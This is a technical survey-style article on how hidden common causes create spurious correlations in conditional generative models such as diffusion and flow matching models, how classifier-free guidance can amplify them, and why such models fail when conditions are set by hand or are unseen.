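# Spurious correlations from hidden common causes in conditional generative models, and why they fail on unseen conditions

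## Conditional generative models, common causes and interventions

A conditional generative model is a machine-learning model that produces data x, such as an image or a series of measurements, from a condition c, such as a text prompt, a label or a medical treatment. Engineers train it on pairs (c, x), most of which record things that happened to occur together. The two may be correlated because c affects x, or because a third variable, called a common cause or confounder, influenced both. The model reproduces the correlation in either case. If the correlation comes from a common cause, the model's samples can be wrong when someone sets c by hand or requests a c that was not in the training data.

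### Generating data from a condition

Many pictures would satisfy a request for a dog picture, and no single one is best. Holderrieth and Erives (2026), in their MIT lecture notes *An Introduction to Flow Matching and Diffusion Models*, therefore treat generation as sampling. The possible pictures form a probability distribution with more weight on those that look more like dogs, and generating a picture means drawing one at random from it. Given a condition c, the picture x is drawn from the conditional distribution p(x|c).

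For images, c might be a prompt asking for a dog on a snowy hill, and x is a long list of pixel values. In a time-series example from *Causal Time Series Generation via Diffusion Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025), c is the temperature and x is the traffic around a school. In biology, AlphaFold3 takes the chemical sequence of a protein and generates the positions of its atoms. In each case, one network handles every value of c and returns some x for any c in the right format, whether or not the training data covered it.

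Generative models come in several designs. A variational autoencoder compresses each example into a short random code and learns to rebuild the example from it, so that new codes yield new examples. A generative adversarial network trains a generator against a second network that learns to distinguish the generator's output from real data. Diffusion models and the closely related flow matching models now dominate image and video generation, and diffusion is also common for time series.

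### Diffusion models, the score and flow matching

Training a diffusion model amounts to repeating four steps:

1. Take a pair (c, x) from the training data.
2. Draw a random time t between 0 and 1, and random Gaussian noise ε of the same size as x.
3. Mix the two into a noisy version, x_t = α_t x + β_t ε. The weights α_t and β_t follow a fixed schedule, so that x_t is pure noise at t = 0 and clean data at t = 1. (Many papers count time the other way.)
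4. Give the network x_t, t and c, let it predict the noise, and adjust its parameters to reduce the squared error ‖ε_θ(x_t, t, c) − ε‖².

The network cannot recover ε exactly, because many clean examples could have led to the same noisy x_t. The prediction that minimizes squared error is the average of the noise implied by each clean example, weighted by how probable that example is given x_t and c. This objective does not depend on why c and x occur together in the data.

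During generation, the sampler starts from pure noise and gives the network the user's c at every step. The network estimates the noise, then the sampler removes a small part of it and usually adds a little fresh noise. This repeats until t = 1.

The same procedure can also be described in terms of the score, ∇ log p_t(x_t|c), which is the gradient of the log-density of the noisy data. The score points in the direction in which a small change to x_t raises its probability fastest. With Gaussian noise, it equals the negative of the best possible noise prediction, divided by β_t. A network that predicts noise has therefore learned the score, and removing noise moves the sample towards data that are probable under c.

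In flow matching, the network learns a velocity instead. The simplest version mixes data x and noise ε along a straight line, x_t = t x + (1 − t) ε, and trains the network to predict the velocity x − ε. Sampling starts from noise and follows the predicted velocity in small steps. No noise is added during these steps, so all the randomness comes from the starting point. The image generator Stable Diffusion 3 was trained this way.

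Diffusion and flow matching, trained perfectly on the same pairs, learn the same p(x|c), so switching from one to the other does not remove confounding. *Diffusion Models* (2025) presents flow matching as a deterministic transport whose samples have the same distribution at every moment as those of the corresponding diffusion. For Gaussian noise, Holderrieth and Erives give a formula that converts the velocity into the score and back. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) likewise traces the variational, score-based and flow-based accounts to one underlying evolution from noise to data.

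Images from plain conditional sampling often matched their prompts poorly, so engineers introduced classifier-free guidance, a sampling rule that exaggerates the difference between the network's predictions with and without the condition. The sampler uses (1 − w) times the unconditional prediction plus w times the conditional one, with w above 1. A single network can make both predictions because engineers delete c from a random share of the examples during training. The resulting samples no longer follow p(x|c) exactly. Holderrieth and Erives call the rule a heuristic justified by its results and say that almost all AI-generated images and videos rely on it heavily, with w at 4 or more.

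### Seeing a condition and setting it

Causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with the effects of actions, has a notation for what the training objective leaves out. In Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), *Causality matters in medical imaging*, an arrow A → B means that forcing A to different values changes how probable the values of B are, all else being constant. A causal graph is a set of such arrows with no loops. A common cause has this shape:

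c ← u → x

Castro and colleagues use sunlight as an example. It damages skin cells and raises vitamin D, so a person's vitamin D level predicts skin damage. But in this causal graph, taking a vitamin D supplement has no effect on skin damage, and the association disappears among people with equal sun exposure.

The traffic example in Xia and colleagues has the same structure. A city has records of temperature (c) and of traffic near a school (x). Summer holidays (u) tend to be hot, and the roads are quiet because the school is closed. The season causes both the heat and the holidays, and the holiday variable stands in for it. Suppose that heat has no effect on how much people drive. The records will still show light traffic on hot days, and a generator trained only on temperature and traffic will mostly produce light traffic when given a high temperature. These samples correctly describe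 traffic on hot days in the past, but they would mislead a planner who wants to know what traffic to expect if the whole year turned hot and the school calendar stayed the same.

Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, a chapter of their textbook on causal inference, separate these two questions. Seeing that c has some value changes nothing in the world; it only narrows attention to the cases where c had that value. Setting c changes the system. The do-operator marks the difference:

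- p(x|c), the observational conditional, is the distribution of x among the cases where c happened to take this value.
- p(x|do(c)), the interventional distribution, is the distribution x would have if someone fixed c at this value in every case, leaving the causes of c untouched.

Setting c means deleting every arrow in the graph that points into c. For example, ice cream sales and violent crime both rise in hot weather. Closing all the ice cream shops would keep sales at zero at any temperature, but it would not change the crime rate.

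The deletion has an algebraic form. Suppose that u influences both c and x, and that c may or may not affect x as well. The joint distribution is then the product p(u) p(c|u) p(x|c,u). Setting c strikes out the middle factor, because c no longer depends on u. Summing over u gives, for seeing and for setting:

p(x|c) = Σ_u p(x|c,u) p(u|c)

p(x|do(c)) = Σ_u p(x|c,u) p(u)

The two distributions differ only in the weights on u. If we observe a hot day, we weight holidays by how common they are among hot days. If we set the heat ourselves, we weight them by how common they are in the whole year. When u and c are independent, the weights are the same, and so are the two distributions. A randomised experiment makes them independent by using a coin toss to decide c, so no arrow from u can enter it. The definition assumes that setting c has no side effects. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell remark that being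 forced to take a drug against one's religious objections may affect recovery in ways that the drug alone does not.

A third kind of question, the counterfactual, concerns a single recorded case. For example, what would traffic have been on a particular hot holiday if the weather had been cool? Here u keeps the value it had on that day.

Ordinary conditional training fits a model to p(x|c), and more data of the same kind only improves that fit. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, argues that nothing in a joint distribution determines how it would change if external conditions changed. Statistical methods alone can therefore neither detect confounding nor correct for it. Doing so requires causal assumptions from outside the data, and unlike many statistical assumptions, these do not become less important as the sample grows. Even a generator that learned p(x|c) perfectly from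 unlimited records of temperature and traffic would have learned the wrong distribution for the planner's purpose.

### Correlations with other origins

A common cause is only one reason c and x might be correlated. Another is a real effect, c → x. If heat did keep people off the roads, a generator should reproduce that effect, and with no confounder p(x|c) would equal p(x|do(c)). Real data often combine a real effect with a common cause. A drug may help patients, while doctors also give it mainly to those who are less ill. Only the part of the correlation that comes from the common cause u is spurious, so a method that removed all dependence between c and x would also remove the drug's effect.

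The arrow can also run from image to label, x → c. In Castro and colleagues' test for labelled images, the image causes the label if digitally editing the image beforehand could have changed the label. This is the case when a dermatologist labels a photograph of a mole "suspicious". A laboratory diagnosis from a biopsy stands for the disease, which causes the mole's appearance, and does not depend on the photograph. Some labels have both origins. A radiologist's report depends on the scan, but it may also depend on blood tests, in which case the patient's illness is a common cause of the scan and the report, and there is also a direct arrow from scan to report.

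By this test most captions are effects of their images, which makes p(x|do(c)) an awkward target for text-to-image models. Changing the caption under a photograph does not change the photograph, so if c is the caption, p(x|do(c)) is p(x), the distribution of all photographs. But a user who types a prompt wants the picture to show what the prompt describes. The causal question makes sense if c stands for the depicted content instead of the words.

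The selection of cases into a dataset can also create a correlation between two variables, even if neither influences the other and they share no cause. *A structural approach to selection bias*, a 2004 paper in the journal *Epidemiology*, traces a range of such biases to one structure, conditioning on a common effect of two variables. One variable is the exposure or a cause of it, and the other is the outcome or a cause of it. For example, if a city archives only days with extreme heat or a traffic jam, every cool day in the archive has a traffic jam. A generator trained on the archive would link cool weather to congestion even if the two were independent over the whole year.

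Strictly speaking, only c ← u → x is confounding. Writers on biased generators often use the word for selection as well, calling a collection of web images "confounded" if two attributes appear together too often, whether or not anything caused both. The same usage appears in work on classifiers. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization*, distinguish correlations due to a common cause from those due to conditioning on a common effect, but then describe the bias in the second case as confounding too. People blur the terms partly because confounding and selection often occur together. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023), in *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, mention collections of coronavirus genomes, in which samples from the United States and Britain predominate. That is a sampling bias, but the virus also spreads along air routes,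 and they note that developed countries can bring confounders into the data along with the bias.

Comparing cases with the same value of a common cause removes the spurious correlation, but doing this with a common effect creates one. An engineer who mistakes a common effect for a common cause and adjusts for it can therefore add a spurious correlation to a sound dataset.

The data cannot always show why two attributes are correlated. ColoredMNIST is a standard test set of tinted handwritten digits, and Qin and colleagues describe a version in which 90% of the zeros are red and 90% of the ones are green. Whoever built the set may have chosen each colour to match the digit. Annotators may have used the colour as a clue to the label when a digit was too blurred to read. Or some rule behind the dataset may have fixed both the digit and its colour. All three explanations can produce the same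 percentages, but changing a digit's colour would change its label only in the second.

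## How a common cause becomes a correlation in generated samples

Even a perfectly trained generator will link heat to empty roads, and the size of its error can be calculated.

### Two mixtures of the same components

In *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction*, Sakurai and Yamanishi (2026) trace the models' spurious correlations to the training loss, which averages over the recorded pairs, weighted by how often they occur. In the traffic example, the network isn't given u, so its best prediction for a hot day has to combine holidays and workdays in the ratio in which they occur among hot days.

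The network thus learns the mixture p(x|c), which weights the components p(x|c,u) by p(u|c), whereas p(x|do(c)) weights the same components by p(u).

Suppose that half of all days are holidays (u = 1), and that 90% of holidays but only 10% of workdays are hot (c = 1). Traffic is light (x = 1) on 80% of holidays and 20% of workdays, whatever the temperature. On average, a thousand days then divide as follows:

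| | Holidays | Workdays | Light traffic overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot days in the records | 450, of which 360 light | 50, of which 10 light | 370 of 500 (0.74) |
| Cool days in the records | 50, of which 40 light | 450, of which 90 light | 130 of 500 (0.26) |
| All days, temperature set by hand | 500, of which 400 light | 500, of which 100 light | 500 of 1,000 (0.5) |

Light traffic is almost three times as common on hot days as on cool ones, although heat has no effect on it. If someone set the temperature by hand, the probability of light traffic would be 0.5 at either setting, because the mix of holidays and workdays would not change.

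A network that fits the records perfectly produces light traffic in 74% of its hot-day samples. Ten thousand hot days in the archive would determine that figure to within about one percentage point, and a million to within about a tenth of a point, but neither would move it closer to 50%. The design of the generator doesn't matter much either. *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding* (Chen, Ruan and Zhang, 2026) reports the observational bias in a variational autoencoder, a generative adversarial network and a diffusion model.

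In a diffusion model, the weights p(u|c) sit inside the score. Differentiating the logarithm of the mixture gives

∇ log p_t(x_t|c) = Σ_u p(u|x_t,c) ∇ log p_t(x_t|c,u)

where p(u|x_t,c) is proportional to p(u|c) p_t(x_t|c,u). At the start of sampling x_t is pure noise and carries no information about u, so the weights are simply p(u|c), and under "hot" the holiday component gets 0.9. Later, the emerging sample itself shifts the weights towards the values of u that fit it. Replacing p(u|c) with p(u) in this formula would give the score of the interventional distribution. The network has no separate setting for p(u|c) that an engineer could change, because it learns the weighted sum as a whole.

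Looking at individual samples will not reveal the problem. *Debiased Counterfactual Generation via Flow Matching from Observations* (Dance, Orbanz and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two distributions have the same support if every condition has at least some minimum probability at every value of the confounder. The same kinds of sample can then occur under both, and only their frequencies differ. A busy road on a hot day is a valid sample from either distribution, but the model produces it 26% of the time when the planner needs 50%.

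### How large the gap can be

The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1. Dance and colleagues use an inequality due to Dobrushin to bound the error from confounding:

TV(p(x|do(c)), p(x|c)) ≤ max over u, u′ of TV(p(x|c,u), p(x|c,u′)) × TV(p(u), p(u|c))

The first factor measures how much the confounder changes the data once the condition is fixed. The second measures how much the mix of u among cases with this condition differs from the mix in the whole population. When u has only two values, subtracting one mixture from the other shows that the bound is exact. For hot days the factors are 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and their product, 0.24, is the gap between 0.74 and 0.5.

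Confounding is harmless if either factor is zero. The first is zero when the confounder makes no difference to x at a given c. For example, if a motorway carries equal traffic on holidays and workdays, estimates of heat's effect from its records would be correct even though holidays tend to be hot. The second is zero when the condition is independent of the confounder, as in a randomised experiment. The error is also very small when both factors are small, because they are multiplied. If both are 0.1, no event's probability is off by more than 0.01.

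The same reasoning applies to individual features of x. Dance and colleagues show that any feature independent of the confounder given c has the same distribution in both mixtures. In images, a confounder might affect the colour, lighting or background but not the object's shape or pose. A generator could then get the shape and pose right but still put the object against the wrong background too often.

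The error can be largest for rare conditions. The cases with condition c are part of the whole population, so p(u) is at least p(c) p(u|c) for every u, which means the second factor is at most 1 − p(c). For a condition that covers 95% of the records, the error is therefore at most 0.05. For a detailed text prompt that matches a handful of captions among billions, the limit is close to 1, which is too loose to be useful.

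### Spurious causality of conditional generation

A user who changes the condition and compares the outputs is running an experiment on the generator. Nam, Mo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Breaking the Spurious Causality of Conditional Generation via Fairness Intervention* that the effect this experiment finds is real. They use the example of a generative adversarial network trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with blond hair as the label. Most of the blond people in the photographs are women, and so are the great majority of the faces the network generates for "blond". If the user keeps the generator's random input fixed and changes only the label, the apparent gender of the face may change too.

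Nam and colleagues call this the "spurious causality of conditional generation". Hair colour and gender are only correlated in the data, but in the generator the hair-colour label causes the gender of the output, because the label is an input to the function that computes the image. The researchers worry that users will think this causal relationship also exists in the real world.

In the traffic example, switching the input from "cool" to "hot" raises the share of light-traffic samples by 48 percentage points. A planner could randomise the input over thousands of runs and estimate this difference precisely, but the estimate would be of the input's effect on the generator's output, not of heat's effect on traffic. The generator learned from records in which heat and holidays were already linked, and randomising its input afterwards doesn't remove that link.

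### What guidance does to the correlation

So far the sampler has drawn from p(x|c) itself. Classifier-free guidance changes the distribution. Writing w, the weight on the conditional prediction, as 1 + ω makes ω the amount of exaggeration, with no guidance at ω = 0. In terms of scores, the sampler follows

(1 + ω) ∇ log p(x|c) − ω ∇ log p(x) = ∇ log [p(x|c)^(1+ω) p(x)^(−ω)]

The right-hand side is the score of a new density, proportional to p(x|c)^(1+ω) p(x)^(−ω). By Bayes' rule p(x|c)/p(x) equals p(c|x)/p(c), and p(c) does not depend on x, so this density is also proportional to

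p(x|c) p(c|x)^ω

Guidance thus favours samples from which the condition would be easy to guess. In the records, light traffic is a good predictor of hot weather because both are more common during holidays. When the condition is hot weather, the formula therefore favours light traffic as strongly as it would if heat itself reduced traffic.

With ω = 2, light traffic on hot days gets the weight 0.74³/0.5² ≈ 1.62 and heavy traffic gets 0.26³/0.5² ≈ 0.07. Rescaling these weights to sum to one gives light traffic a probability of about 0.96. On cool days, the probability of light traffic falls from 0.26 to about 0.04. At ω = 3, which corresponds to w = 4, the hot-day probability is about 0.985. The interventional probability is 0.5 in all these cases.

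Guidance can make a majority outcome less common. For a binary x, the formula multiplies the log-odds of x given c by 1 + ω and subtracts ω times the overall log-odds of x. Guidance therefore raises an outcome's share only if the outcome is more common under c than it is overall. Suppose that women make up 55% of a model's unguided images for some occupation, but 62% of its images without a prompt. With ω = 2, guidance reduces their share for that occupation from 55% to about 41%.

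Real images differ in many more ways than this. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) derives the general rule for two groups of images, such as pictures of men and of women. In the notation used here, guidance multiplies the odds of one group against the other by the ratio of their average values of p(c|x)^ω. If p(c|x) has the same distribution in both groups, the groups' shares stay the same at every guidance strength.

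All of this describes the target density of guidance, which real samplers only approximate. During sampling, the two scores belong to noisy versions of p(x|c) and p(x), and combining them does not give the score of a noisy version of the target density. *What does guidance do?* (2024) gives a simple example. If each x either certainly has the condition or certainly lacks it, p(c|x) is always 0 or 1, and raising it to a power changes nothing. Stronger guidance therefore leaves the target density unchanged, but it still pushes the samples towards the edge of the guided class.

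Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, exactly solve the case where p(x|c) is a mixture of Gaussians and p(x) is a single Gaussian. In this case, guidance exaggerates how each component differs from the overall mean and concentrates samples around the one generated from zero initial noise. This matches what practitioners see, which *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026) summarises as closer adherence to the condition, often with less variety and oversaturated colours.

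A similar mismatch occurs with discrete data. In the examples in *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025), the samples depart from the intended density at every positive guidance strength, though weak guidance moves them only slightly from p(x|c). The figure of 0.96 therefore applies to an ideal sampler, and a real one could produce a higher or lower value.

### Amplification in text-to-image models

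According to the formula, image generators should often show stronger correlations than their training data. Researchers have tested this mostly with gender and occupation, and the hardest part is choosing the right training images for the comparison.

In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) generated pictures of 62 occupations with Stable Diffusion. For each occupation, they generated 500 images from each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They compared the share of women in these pictures with the share in training images whose captions named the occupation, and defined amplification as how much further the share was from 50% in the generated pictures than in the training images. Amplification averaged 12.57 percentage points, which is surprising for a model trained to match its data.

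Much of the difference came from how the prompts and captions were worded. Prompts in such tests leave out gender, but more than half of the training captions mention it, particularly when it is unexpected. Captions stated the gender of 68% of female mechanics and only 30% of male ones. "Female mechanic" and "mechanic" are different conditions, so a perfect model given the prompt "mechanic" would reproduce the gender mix of the training images whose captions don't mention gender. For engineers, women appeared in 25% of all training images but in 10% of those without gender words in the caption, which matches the 10% in the generated images.

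Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with better-matched texts:

| Texts compared (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | Average amplification, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Prompts with any caption naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Prompts with captions free of gender words | 8.66 |
| Prompts with the captions closest in wording | 6.76 |
| Prompts with close captions free of gender words | 4.35 |
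| Training captions reused as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure is lower than a user should expect because it includes captions that state the gender, which the model nearly always follows, leaving little to amplify. Among reused captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points. Amplification also varied widely between the prompts behind the 4.35 in the row above, from 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" to 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". Wording accounts for most of the apparent amplification in this model, but not all of it.

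Later work with far more data also points to the training set as the main source of the bias. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) labelled the perceived gender of people in about 200 million image regions from a public training set. A linear fit to how often each gender appeared with a given category in the captions predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in Stable Diffusion and in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. This does not rule out amplification, since a line can fit well and have a slope greater than one.

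Other studies use real-world statistics as their baseline. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) compares generated images with the share of women in each occupation in the United States. The models tended to show a larger share of men than the workforce contains, but they also exaggerated female majorities in many occupations. Such a comparison measures the combined effect of the data and the model, so it cannot show whether a model amplified the biases in its training data or merely copied them, as Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) warn in *How I Met Your Bias*.

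Kim and colleagues avoided the problem by using artificial data whose correlations they set themselves. They coloured handwritten digits red or green, with the share of red rising from 20% to 80% across the ten digits, and trained a diffusion model to generate a requested digit. Without guidance, the shares of red in the output differed from those in the training data by no more than 2 percentage points, as expected from the mixture argument when the model fits well. This difference grew with guidance, and about two thirds of the increase occurred between the two lowest settings.

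They then guided one diffusion model with each of two classifiers, which are networks that estimate p(c|x) directly. One classifier was trained on the original digits and the other on a copy with the colour ratios reversed. The model amplified the colours in opposite directions depending on the classifier. The diffusion model was the same in both runs, so this is strong evidence that guidance itself produced the amplification.

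The digit results also supported the prediction about the overall average. Guidance should make red more common only for digits that are redder than the average, which was 50% by construction, and the measured turning point was 45%. For two recent image generators, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2, the turning points were 61% and 63% women, which suggests that both models generate more women than men when they get no prompt. Guidance could therefore erase a small female majority in an occupation. On FLUX.2, stronger guidance increased the majority gender's share for 96.2% of prompts about occupations in which most American workers are men, but for only 39.6% of prompts about those in which most are women.

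Kim and colleagues tested this explanation by shifting the empty prompt's internal representation towards "male". The turning points moved to 52% and 50%, and the difference between male and female amplification shrank. Neither model's training data are public, so nobody outside the companies can say why the unprompted output leans female. Kim and colleagues raise the possibility that an attempt to balance the data caused the lean and then backfired at the guidance settings people use.

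The number of sampling steps also matters. When Roos and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion 2.1 with "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and varied only the number of steps, the share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%. In models trained on small datasets with a known bias, weak guidance and few steps could bring the bias below the level in the data, while strong guidance raised it above that level. They tentatively attribute the effect of few steps to numerical errors, which move some samples off the usual path and into rarer groups. They suggest that sampling with a very large number of steps comes closest to what a model has learned. A claim that a model "amplifies bias" is therefore incomplete without the sampler settings.

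Guidance cannot be the only cause, because Nam and colleagues also found stronger imbalances in generative adversarial networks than in their training data, and these networks do not normally use guidance. *Diffusing DeBias* (2025) uses this tendency to reduce bias. It trains a diffusion model on strongly correlated data, generates images that follow the correlation, and uses them to train a deliberately biased classifier that helps to correct another classifier.

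The evidence is thinner for objects that appear together. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) describes how generators add things that the prompt did not mention, apparently because those things usually appear in such scenes. *Image Generation from Contextually-Contradictory Prompts* (2025) reports that models often fail when a prompt combines things in a way that conflicts with correlations in the training data. *DOS* (2025) counts pairs of objects in captions and finds that objects with different typical backgrounds seldom share a caption. Generators often get such pairs wrong. These findings are consistent with models learning a correlation between objects, but none of them measures whether the correlation is stronger in the output than in the training data.

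*Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares which visual concepts occur together in generated and natural images. The generated images had about as many pairings overall as the natural ones, but the paper suggests that the models may pair different concepts. That would distort the correlations rather than strengthen them uniformly.

### When the correlation belongs in the samples

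A model should reproduce the correlation when it predicts within the same population and the conditions arise as they did in the records. If a day next month is forecast to be hot, and the climate and school calendar are unchanged, that day is probably a holiday, and the correct probability of light traffic is 0.74. The model should also reproduce the correlation when filling gaps in the city's archive or making a synthetic copy of it, since both tasks need the traffic that goes with the recorded weather.

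Removing the correlation would make these predictions worse. A common score for a probability forecast is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), where lower is better. On hot days, a forecast of 0.74 scores 0.19, the interventional 0.5 scores 0.25, and the guided 0.96 scores 0.24. Guidance at ω = 2 has made the generator's forecasts almost as poor as forecasts made without using the weather, and it has also moved the planner's answer further from the truth.

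For pictures of people, neither distribution is automatically the right target. In the traffic example, the population's mix of u is an even split, but in other cases it may not be. Dance and colleagues generate faces of women with the whole dataset's distribution of hair colour, because blond hair is more common among the women than in the dataset as a whole. They note that this target can be useful even when it is not the result of any causal intervention. Nam and colleagues allow either the proportions in the data or a chosen fair distribution. Whether to show equal numbers of male and female engineers is a choice about how to represent people, and estimating p(x|do(c)) does not settle it.

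## Why the correlation fails when conditions are new or set by hand

A forecaster who observes a temperature and a planner who plans to set it can enter the same value into the same model, but only the forecaster will get a correct answer, because the correct answer depends on how the temperature came about. Many requests also involve a value or combination missing from the training data, which is a separate problem.

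### Four kinds of request

Suppose that the city's archive records the temperature in degrees and whether there was fog. A request can depart from the archive in four ways:

- A familiar value assigned in a new way: the archive has many days at 30 °C, and the planner sets every day to 30 °C, holiday or not.
- A new combination of familiar values: the archive has hot days and foggy days, but no day that was both.
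- A value between those seen: the archive has days at 24 °C and 26 °C, but none at 25 °C.
- A value outside their range: the hottest day in the archive reached 36 °C, and the planner asks about 45 °C.

Foggy heat, 25 °C and 45 °C are unseen conditions, but the planner's 30 °C appeared many times in the training data.

Temperatures have an obvious order, but a drug or a prompt reaches the network as a long list of numbers, and two drugs with similar numbers may act differently. Whether a new drug lies "between" known ones therefore depends on how engineers encode it. According to *Shortest-Path Flow Matching with Mixture-Conditioned Bases for OOD Generalization to Unseen Conditions* (Rubbi, Akbarnejad et al., 2026), standard conditional models can interpolate among their training conditions but tend to degrade sharply on held-out ones. Their samples then look too much like an average or lack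 the effect specific to the new condition.

### Wrong target or missing data

A generator can fail because it learned the wrong distribution or because it lacked the data to learn the right one. Only the first cause applies in the traffic example, because the records contain plenty of hot days, both holidays and workdays.

In weather forecasting, a model can fail on new conditions because of missing data alone. The condition is the current state of the atmosphere, which arises the same way in training and in use, so p(x|c) is the right target. *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (Tsakonas, Ivaldi and Mouret, 2026) cites an experiment in which the AI weather model FourCastNet was trained without tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. The model could not forecast Category 5 storms and predicted mild conditions instead.

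Missing data do not always lead to failure. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes a generator that produced many storms in an extreme region withheld from its training. Models can also predict rare events well when some examples are available. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), a study of 178 tropical cyclones, two operational AI models improved on a physics-based ensemble by a larger relative margin near cyclones than globally.

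Predicting well outside the training range depends on assumptions about the shape of the true relationship. In *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020) prove that if this relationship could be any continuous function, no model's error there can be bounded. For any model, some data-generating process matches the training distribution exactly but makes that error arbitrarily large.

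A limit on how steeply x changes with c helps bound the error outside the data. Suppose x can change by at most K per unit of c, and the requested condition lies a distance δ outside the data. Two functions that respect this limit and agree at the edge of the data can differ by at most 2δK at the requested condition. If the confounding is gone, a predictor that respects the limit and is correct within the data adds at most 4δ²K² to the smallest achievable squared error. This guarantee is useful for 37 °C but much weaker for 45 °C, which is farther from the data.

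Even a formula for the correct target may not be enough. Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, consider two treatments, a and b, that researchers have tested only separately. If each treatment changes its own part of the system and leaves the other part's mechanism alone, then

p(x|do(a), do(b)) ∝ p(x|do(a)) p(x|do(b)) / p₀(x)

where p₀ is the distribution without treatment. In terms of scores, one adds the scores for the two treatments and subtracts the untreated score. Nothing here is confounded, and the formula gives the target exactly. But cells that are typical after both treatments may be very rare after either one alone, so the network has seen little data near them and estimates the scores badly there. Soiffer and colleagues find that this error often outweighs the one introduced by adding scores of noisy data, and that a method for correcting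 the latter can make the samples worse.

Both failures would occur together in a city where no workday had ever been hot. All its hot days would be holidays, and the model would produce light traffic on 80% of them. Giving the network u as an extra input would not help, because the records contain no hot workdays from which to learn p(x|c,u). This violates positivity, which requires every condition to have non-zero probability at every value of the confounder.

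Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) found a similar division with coloured digits in *CoInD*. Unequal frequencies of the digit-colour pairs hurt results only when the model had to combine a digit and a colour it had learned separately. When some pairs were missing altogether, the model also failed when asked for a pair directly.

### A worked example with doses

With a continuous condition, the error from confounding can grow without limit. Suppose that doctors give more of a drug to sicker patients, and that both the drug and the illness cause fatigue. Let u be the severity of the illness, c the dose and x the fatigue, each measured from its average:

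- u is standard normal.
- c = u + noise, where the noise has variance 1.
- x = c + 2u + noise, where the noise again has variance 1 and is independent of everything else.

One extra unit of the drug adds one unit of fatigue, so the causal slope is 1. Half the variance of c comes from u, so patients with dose c have an average severity of c/2. Their average fatigue is c + 2(c/2) = 2c, and a model trained on doses and fatigue learns a slope of 2. If someone sets the dose by hand, severity averages zero at every dose, and average fatigue is c. At c = 5, the model predicts an average fatigue of 10, but setting the dose to 5 produces an average of 5.

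When someone sets the dose by hand, the model's samples centre on the wrong value and also vary too little around it. Among patients whom doctors gave dose c, fatigue has variance 3, because the dose gives some information about severity. A dose set by hand gives none, so the variance is 5.

This error occurs even at doses that are common in the records. At c = 1, for example, the model predicts an average of 2 instead of 1. The error in the average equals c, so it is larger at more extreme doses.

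Now suppose a doctor chose the dose of 5 in the usual way. Only about one patient in 5,000 gets that much, and these patients have an average severity of 2.5. Their average fatigue is 5 + 2 × 2.5 = 10, as the model predicts. The prediction would still be correct if the training records stopped at c = 3, provided that the network continues the line. The learned correlation therefore fails because people change how they assign the condition, not merely because the value is new.

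The change can also be partial, so that severity still influences the dose. If a hospital adds 3 units to every dose, patients now on 5 would previously have received 2. Their average severity is 1, so the correct prediction for them is 7. Christiansen and colleagues call this kind of change confounding-preserving. A confounding-removing change, such as setting the dose by hand, stops severity from influencing the dose.

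We cannot tell from the records that the causal slope is 1. Suppose that nothing confounds dose and fatigue, that doses have variance 2, and that fatigue is 2c plus noise of variance 3. The joint distribution of c and x is the same as before, but setting the dose to 5 now gives an average fatigue of 10. Christiansen and colleagues mention that the causal function is generally not identifiable in this linear Gaussian setting, meaning that the observed distribution and the stated assumptions do not determine it uniquely.

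On the original records, the causal slope predicts less accurately than the learned one. Predicting c has a mean squared error of 5, compared with 3 for predicting 2c. When someone sets the dose to 5, the causal prediction still has an error of 5, but the learned one has an error of 30. Christiansen and colleagues prove a general version of this result for models in which the confounder's contribution to x is additive. If the possible changes include at least one that removes the confounding, no predictor has a lower worst-case error than the causal function.

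### The argument and its weak points

The case against trusting the learned correlation has four premises:

1. Training fits the model to p(x|c).
2. This distribution combines the effect of c on x with the information that c carries about u.
3. When someone sets c by hand, c no longer carries that information.
4. The network extends the dependence it learned to values of c that training did not cover.

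Only unseen conditions need premise 4. The others are enough to make samples wrong at familiar values.

Real networks do not fit p(x|c) perfectly. During training, a diffusion model sees noisy images that lie in thin shells around the training images. *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that samples from a large model trained on ImageNet, a standard image collection, leave these shells very early in sampling. Much of the model's output therefore depends on how the network extrapolates, which the training objective does not determine. This is a serious objection to treating the model as a perfect copy of its data, but it gives no reason to expect the errors to cancel the confounding. Kim and colleagues' unguided digit generator, for example, still reproduced the correlated colours closely.

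The condition may also carry no extra information about u. A prompt for "a hot workday" states the confounder, and a long caption may state everything that matters. Assigning the condition at random has the same effect, and in classification even a small share of randomly assigned data can greatly reduce reliance on a spurious feature. Sreekumar and Boddeti trained small classifiers on mixtures of observational data and data in which they had set a variable independently of its causes. On an easy task, the classifiers relied on the spurious feature only when about 99% of the data were observational.

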